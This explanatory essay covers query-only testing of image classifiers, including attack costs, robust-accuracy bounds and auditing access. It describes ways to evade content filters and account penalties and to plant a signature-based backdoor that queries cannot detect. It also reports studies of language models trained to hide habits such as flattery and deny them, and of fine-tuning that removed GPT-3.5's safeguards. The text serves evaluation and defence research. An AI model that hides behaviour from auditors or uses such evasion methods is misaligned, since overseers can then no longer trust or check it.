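Debenedetti and colleagues estimated real penalties from the rules that social networks published in 2023. Meta stopped a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. A Facebook album could hold 1,000 photographs. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations". From these rules, Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that one account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many allowed images as forbidden ones. The modified HopSkipJump attack would still take more than 15 months on one account at Twitter's daily limit.

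They also tested RayS on a commercial filter that rates how likely an image is to contain nudity or other adult content. To reach a typical l-infinity distance of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The modified attack needed 311, with 79 flagged. At seven violations per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were noticeable, but the images still showed what the filter was meant to block.

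The filter imposed no penalties, so the account numbers come from applying Meta's rules to another company's service and counting a one-day restriction as the loss of an account. An attacker willing to wait a day could use each account until its tenth violation, which would reduce the numbers to 8 and 18. Newer attacks might need even fewer accounts. If a filter flagged all 39 queries in a median DPAttack run, the attacker would use up six accounts at seven violations each, though Liu and colleagues measured that median on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, not on a content filter.

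Penalties may work better alongside a detector that compares queries. A line search avoids penalties by sending many images that each differ only slightly from the last, and Blacklight rejects such images. OARS avoids rejection by keeping its queries further apart. An attacker facing both defenses would have to find steps small enough to avoid most penalties and large enough to avoid rejection. Debenedetti and colleagues left such detectors out of their analysis, so how much harder the combination would make an attack is still unknown.

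## What a query-only test can reveal

A researcher can test a model's robustness by sending it the same queries that an attacker would. A successful attack definitely shows that the model is vulnerable, whatever defense it has, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

### One adversarial example is enough

Suppose a provider claims that nobody can fool its classifier by changing each number in a photograph by at most 0.05. If a tester finds a photograph that the service classifies correctly, and a copy within that limit that it misclassifies, the claim is false for that photograph. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works or which defenses protect it, because the wrong answer came from the complete service. When DPAttack fooled Google's image-labelling service in 2026, for example, it also got past any unannounced defenses that Google was running.

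The provider has to state the limits of its claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, the defense's claims are often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

If a defense adds random noise, one wrong answer isn't enough to show that an attack worked. The noise occasionally changes the label of an ordinary photograph, so an attack that sends thousands of queries and stops at the first wrong answer may have stopped on an error caused by the noise alone. The tester should send the finished image again, perhaps 100 times, and report how often the model gets it wrong.

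### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and that no change within the budget can make it misclassify. Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still gets right. The attack may miss adversarial examples, but it can't find any that don't exist. For the tested images, therefore,

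true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy left by the attack

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right. A gradient attack with full access leaves 60 of them correctly classified, and a query attack with the same perturbation budget leaves 30. The results might overlap like this:

| | Query attack fails | Query attack succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack fails | 25 | 35 | 60 |
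| Gradient attack succeeds | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

A tester who ran only the gradient attack would report a robust accuracy of 60%. The query attack lowers the upper limit to 30%, and since only 25 of the 100 photographs withstood both attacks, the true figure is at most 25% and could be zero. These figures are also subject to sampling error. If 30 of 100 random photographs withstand an attack, the share among all photographs could easily be nine points higher or lower.

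*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the robustness measured with that attack and the model's true robustness. In the example, obscurity to the gradient attack is at least 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. Many defenses against query attacks also work by obscurity. A service that rounds its scores is obscure to NES with narrow probes, but HopSkipJump can still find the adversarial examples. The fixed-threshold detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested had an obscurity of at least 78 points to ordinary HopSkipJump, because a version of the attack trained against the detector did that much better.

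### How a query attack exposes masked gradients

An attacker with full access to a model can also run any query attack, so more access should never make the model look more robust. If a gradient attack leaves 60% accuracy and a query attack leaves 30%, the gradient attack must have missed adversarial examples, often because the defense masks the gradient.

The two-pixel model shows how this happens. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.02 before classifying the image. A tiny change to (0.50, 0.50) then has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A query attack can make larger changes, such as moving each pixel up or down by 0.04:

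| Direction v | Dog score at x + 0.04v | Dog score at x − 0.04v | Difference × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.416 | 0.384 | (0.032, 0.032) |
| (1, −1) | 0.448 | 0.352 | (0.096, −0.096) |

The last column adds up to (0.128, −0.064). Dividing by 2 × 2 × 0.04 gives (0.8, −0.4), exactly the slope that the rounding had hidden. Moving each pixel by 0.10 in the direction of its slope's sign gives (0.60, 0.40), where "dog" scores 0.52, so the adversarial example still exists despite the rounding.

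This method, called SPSA, resembles NES except that every number in the noise is +1 or −1. Uesato and colleagues used it to bring several published defenses close to zero accuracy. They also tried NES and thought the choice between such methods mattered little. The table compares the accuracy they measured using the original kind of test with the upper bound they reached using stronger attacks. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

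| Defense | Images | Original kind of test | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | under 47% |
| Non-differentiable processing | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random processing | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend uses a second neural network to make each image look more like an ordinary photograph before the classifier receives it. Its original test overstated its robust accuracy by at least 65 points. Only adversarial training had about the same robust accuracy in both tests. Masked gradients don't explain every drop in the table, since some of the original tests used transfer attacks. Uesato and colleagues describe one defense that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

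When the gradient isn't masked, a gradient attack should do at least as well as a query attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports this pattern for a model trained to resist adversarial examples, which kept 61.1% accuracy under the gradient attack and 64.9% under SPSA, a query attack. SPSA also rarely found a better perturbation for any single image. It used 40 rounds of 8,192 random draws, or at least 327,680 queries per image. That would have cost $786 per image at Clarifai's old price, but researchers who test their own model pay only for computing time.

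A query attack can outperform a gradient attack even when the gradient isn't masked, if the tester gave the gradient attack too few steps or a bad step length. The tester can check for this by running the gradient attack for longer and from more starting points. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the gradient attack did far worse than Square Attack even with 100 restarts, so poor settings were an unlikely explanation.

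### Nine defenses and the attacker's training data

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) instead used queries to train a substitute model. The attacker has some of the target model's training images, asks the target to label them, and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to make altered copies of the images, has the target label those too, and trains again, for four rounds in all. Finally, the attacker uses the substitute to make adversarial examples for a transfer attack. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, training the substitute takes at least 200,000 queries, or about $480 at Clarifai's old price, but the attacker can then use it on any number of images.

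One study tested nine defenses, most of which process the image before classifying it, combine several models or change the network's design. On each of two image collections, seven of the nine raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over no defense. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were BUZz, which rejects an image if its several classifiers disagree, and Odds, which adds noise to copies of an image and checks for suspicious shifts in the scores.

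The amount of training data available to the attacker made a large difference. These are accuracies under the strongest attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, calculated from Mahmood and colleagues' results. ECOC is a defense that represents each class with an error-correcting code.

| Attacker's share of the training data | No defense | ECOC | Odds | BUZz-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
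| 25% | 59.7% | 41.4% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 28.1% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 22.9% | 57.8% | 92.6% |

A tester with only 500 training images would have concluded that ECOC adds 14 points of accuracy. With 12,500 images, the same tester would have found that ECOC lowers it by 18 points. More data did not always help the attacker this much. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, the undefended model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 13.5% when the attacker's share of the training data rose from 1% to 25%, but having all the data lowered it only to 11.1%.

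All five figures for the undefended CIFAR-10 model are correct upper bounds, but even the lowest, 25.9%, is probably far above the true value. Square Attack reduced another undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.1% within 2,500 queries. The figures for the defenses may also be too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already used full access to show flaws in Odds. Mahmood and colleagues, who say they don't claim to have broken any defense, left out attacks that rely on queries alone because a little random noise might stop them.

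BUZz-8's 92.6% in the attack test also needs careful interpretation, because it is higher than the model's accuracy on unaltered images, about 76%. The test counts a rejected image as a success for the defense, but an honest customer whose photograph is rejected gets no answer.

### What the attacker knows

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers for which the attacker doesn't have the model, and sorted them by what the attacker knows:

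| Part of the classification | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Query access | none, or queries that the attacker can adjust after each answer |
| Answer | label only, some of the scores, or all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's own data | no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's kind of training data |
| Quantity of that data | too little to train a useful model, or enough |

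They also record whether the attacker has a ready-made substitute model, which may give the attacker the benefit of good training data without the data itself. Many combinations had no attack designed for them, including an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although this may be the most common situation in practice. Only one attack, Ilyas and colleagues' version of NES, was designed for top-k access.

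Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top class and its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack did much better than NES but mostly worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. The attacks that used the score were weaker despite having more information, so a defense tested only with them would look stronger than it is.

Earlier researchers had reported that ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used none. In their next experiment, Suya and colleagues corrected this unfair comparison by giving Square Attack the same four models. Their version first tries an adversarial example prepared on the substitutes and runs Square Attack only if that example fails.

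| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, four substitutes | 100% | 117 |

Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. In targeted tests, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it long enough. It did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but each of its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both attacks ran for 30 minutes. Success on the substitute was a poor guide to when to stop, because it reached 100% almost immediately while success on the target kept rising. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, comparing them by running time, and including hard cases such as targeted attacks, small budgets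 and adversarially trained models.

### What a report has to state

A robust accuracy figure means little unless readers know what the attacker could do. Besides the perturbation budget, a report needs to state at least five details, each of which has changed the results of earlier tests substantially:

- whether the attacker saw all the scores, some of them or only the label
- how many queries the attacker could send
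- which data and substitute models the attacker started with
- whether the attack had to reach a chosen class or could cause any wrong answer
- whether the defense was running during the attack

The defense should run from the first query to the last, and the query count should include any queries the attacker used to study the defense or practise the attack. If the defense rejects queries, testers should also report whether the attack stopped at the first rejection or continued.

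Readers also need to know which images a percentage covers. In the example with 100 photographs, the 60 that withstood the gradient attack are 60% of all the photographs but 67% of the 90 that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) counts only correctly classified images for most of its results, but not for one of its main comparisons.

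The report should also explain how the tester adapted the attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish between giving an attack new controls, such as a way to rotate each query, and adjusting all the controls together in response to the target's outputs. An attack with the right controls can still fail if they are poorly set. Poor settings may explain why HopSkipJump with OARS never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in Lee, Fang and Chang's 2026 test, although it usually did in Feng and colleagues' earlier test. If both tests used the same limits, the later failure doesn't invalidate the earlier successes, because the adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues found still exist.

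## What a query-only test cannot establish

If a tester sends a service thousands of ordinary inputs and finds no mistake, mistakes are probably rare among inputs of that kind. This is very little evidence that the service would withstand an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs on purpose. Running attacks as part of the test helps, but an attack may fail only because its search method was poor.

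### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random and independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^10,000. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on at most about 0.03% of inputs. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. At Clarifai's old price, 10,000 tests would cost $24. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take three billion tests and cost $7.2 million.

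A failure rate of 0.03% still allows 300 mistakes a day at a service that handles a million queries daily. The test's bound on the failure rate also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tester's, so a test on holiday photographs gives no bound for night-time stills from a security camera.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a test that uses random inputs can miss changes that an attacker would find. Suppose a model classifies a small colour photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and its scores change linearly and depend equally on every number. For each number, either raising or lowering it brings the wrong class closer. Suppose also that moving every number the right way by the full perturbation budget would change the score by twice as much as the attacker needs. A tester who moves each number up or down at random then succeeds only if at least three quarters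 of them go the right way. This is as likely as getting at least 2,304 heads in 3,072 coin tosses, a chance of less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. An attacker who can see the scores can find the right direction for every number with 3,073 queries, one for the original photograph and one for each number.

If the tester runs an attack, the sampling bound applies only to that attack. An attack that fails on all 100 randomly chosen photographs would probably succeed on at most 3% of similar ones, but a different attack might succeed on all of them. Standard attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight, but OARS later reached 99%. The thousands of queries within one attack don't count as independent tests, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

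### A backdoor that queries can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain a backdoor, or hidden mechanism, that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the model does well when the bank tests it on a sample of applications. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

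A simple backdoor reacts to a secret pattern. An image version could divide the pixels into groups and check whether each group adds up to an odd or an even number. With four groups of two pixels, somebody who knows the pattern could match it like this:

| Pixels | Sum | Secret pattern | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210, 31 | 241 (odd) | odd | none |
| 120, 80 | 200 (even) | odd | 120 becomes 121 |
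| 161, 145 | 306 (even) | even | none |
| 60, 95 | 155 (odd) | even | 60 becomes 61 |

With four groups, one image in 16 would match the backdoor's pattern by accident. With 2,048 groups, the chance is one in 2²⁰⁴⁸, so neither honest customers nor testers would ever set off the backdoor. But anyone who reads the model, or sees enough altered images, can work out the pattern and use it too.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoor works as follows:

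1. The company creates a secret key and a public key.
2. It treats every input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y for the answer it may want, and a slot σ that is long enough for a signature.
3. It adds a step to the model that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of w and y.
4. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its ordinary answer. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that y specifies.
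5. To use the backdoor, the company leaves w unchanged, sets y, signs both with the secret key and writes the signature into σ.

A common type of signature is 512 bits long. In an image, the company could store the signature and y in the lowest bit of each of 513 brightness values. Each value would change by at most 1/255, or about 0.004, far below the usual l-infinity budget of 0.05.

The models with and without the backdoor give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester who found an input where they differ would have forged a signature, so no efficient query test can tell the models apart unless it breaks the signature scheme. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has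 proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof applies to any training procedure, including an ideal one that produces models without adversarial examples. Adding the backdoor to such a model would create an adversarial example very close to every input, so its true robust accuracy would be zero. A query test would still measure the same robust accuracy as it would without the backdoor.

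### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes a dishonest trainer. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain such backdoors or that ordinary adversarial examples are hard to find. DPAttack often finds adversarial examples within a few dozen queries. Outsiders can't use the signature backdoor, even after seeing many signed inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can inspect the network may notice the signature check, but they also describe a backdoor that full access doesn't reveal. It works for a simple kind of network whose first layer has random weights. The company draws these weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret built in. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the difference, even with all the weights and training data. However,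 the same change activates this backdoor on every input, so anyone who compares one altered input with its original learns the key and can use it too.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples can't get this kind of protection. The model has to learn the backdoor's rule from those examples, so a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. In tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule had a simple secret, and both failed when it relied on a hard cryptographic problem. The defender still needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and access to the model doesn't provide them. The result doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because in those the company writes the backdoor into the model or tampers with the random numbers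 used in training.

A customer can also weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that queries the model with many noisy copies of each input and averages the answers. Two images that are close together have almost the same noisy copies, so their averages must be similar whatever the model does. For a score between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the averages of two images at an l2 distance of r can differ by at most

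2Φ(r / 2s) − 1

where Φ(z) is again the chance that a standard normal number is below z. The 513 changed values in the signature example give an l2 distance of at most √513 / 255 = 0.089. If s is 0.25, the average can then change by no more than 0.14. An image with an average "cat" score of 0.70 would keep a score of at least 0.56, and 10,000 queries are enough to estimate the average to within about one percentage point.

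This guarantee needs only queries, but it applies to the averaged answers, not the model itself, and covers only small changes. For a small colour photograph, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 allows an l2 distance of 2.77. At that distance the formula gives a limit of almost 1, which guarantees almost nothing. A company that knows how much noise the customer adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

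### Whether auditors need more than queries

Auditors, who check AI systems for risks, can often only query them. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), this is common for outside researchers, while a company's own teams may see everything. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar problem for regulators investigating an incident, who can see only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates.

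Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get more than query access. They point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a model. An auditor with full access can compute the gradient directly instead of estimating it from queries, retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns, or study its weights and activations.

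Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which this doesn't seem to happen. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the user was conservative or liberal. The paper also calls for auditors to see training data, code and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or run their tools on its servers without copying the model. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for interpreting a model's internal numbers are still imperfect, and that an audit can fail even with full access.

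*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum an auditor needs and stresses its advantages: the same test works on any model, the company reveals less, and the auditor observes the system's actual behavior. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access, and in later experiments the answer varied by task.

A tester limited to prompts can wrongly conclude that a model has lost knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a language model that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and tried eight methods of removing this knowledge. The best method reduced its accuracy to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The strongest of five attacks that changed only the prompt raised accuracy to 28%, although two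 of the five used gradients, which ordinary customers don't have. The strongest attack that changed the model itself raised it to 66%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got the opposite result on another task. They trained 56 language models to have a hidden habit, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the habit in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. Tools that generated many varied prompts raised this to 51.6% to 58.0%, and no tool that used the model's internal numbers did as well. More access therefore helps only if the auditor has methods that use it well. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the habit in 42% of runs, so finding nothing would have been weak evidence that a model had no hidden habit.

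Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, conclude that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. When the auditor measured how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries helped more than deeper access, because the difference is in the classifier's answers. In another test, the auditor had to detect a provider that secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. With labels alone, detection was no better than chance, however many queries the auditor sent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seeing the model's score improved detection by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal numbers added about 0.11 more.

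That test used small classifiers on artificial data, but it shows that all query tests rely on the provider treating the tester like any other customer. A provider that recognized the tester could answer with a different model or switch on a stricter detector.

### If attackers have only queries

A provider may object that a query-only test matches the threat because its attackers can only send queries, and for some claims this is right. If the provider claims that an attack costs at least $5,000 in fees, a tester has to count the queries an attack needs, which a gradient attack doesn't measure. Testing a detector like Blacklight also requires sending it queries. Even a tester with full access should run query attacks, because a gradient attack can miss adversarial examples when a defense masks the gradient.

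But the objection depends on attackers never having more access than the tester had. If the model's weights leak, an attacker can prepare an adversarial example offline, where rate limits, hidden scores and stateful detectors can't interfere, and then send a single query. Relying on secret weights is close to security by obscurity, because replacing them after a leak means training a new model. Some providers also let customers retrain a model without seeing its weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which as few as ten training examples were enough to get past GPT-3.5's safeguards.

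An attacker can also build a copy of the model from its outputs, as Mahmood and colleagues did, and then use it to attack any number of images. A test that allows 10,000 queries per image doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker builds the copy before choosing an image.

An attacker can use an openly available model as the substitute in a transfer attack. In 2024, Casper and colleagues reported that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the leading language models, had been prepared on open models. A query test can include transfer attacks, but its result then depends on whether the tester's substitutes are as good as the attacker's.

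A low query limit can also make a model look safer than it is. A tester who allowed RayS only 100 queries per image would have counted three quarters of Liu and colleagues' images as safe, although RayS fooled the model on most of those within 1,000 queries.

A better attack can also overturn a result, even when the attacker's access and budget stay the same. In 2019, when HopSkipJump was the best label-only attack described here, a provider that returned only labels might have considered a limit of 100 queries a day safe. By 2026, DPAttack could fool an ordinary classifier on most photographs within that limit. The provider could have run a gradient attack in 2019 and learned that the adversarial examples existed, and that the limit would work only until somebody found a faster way to search for them.
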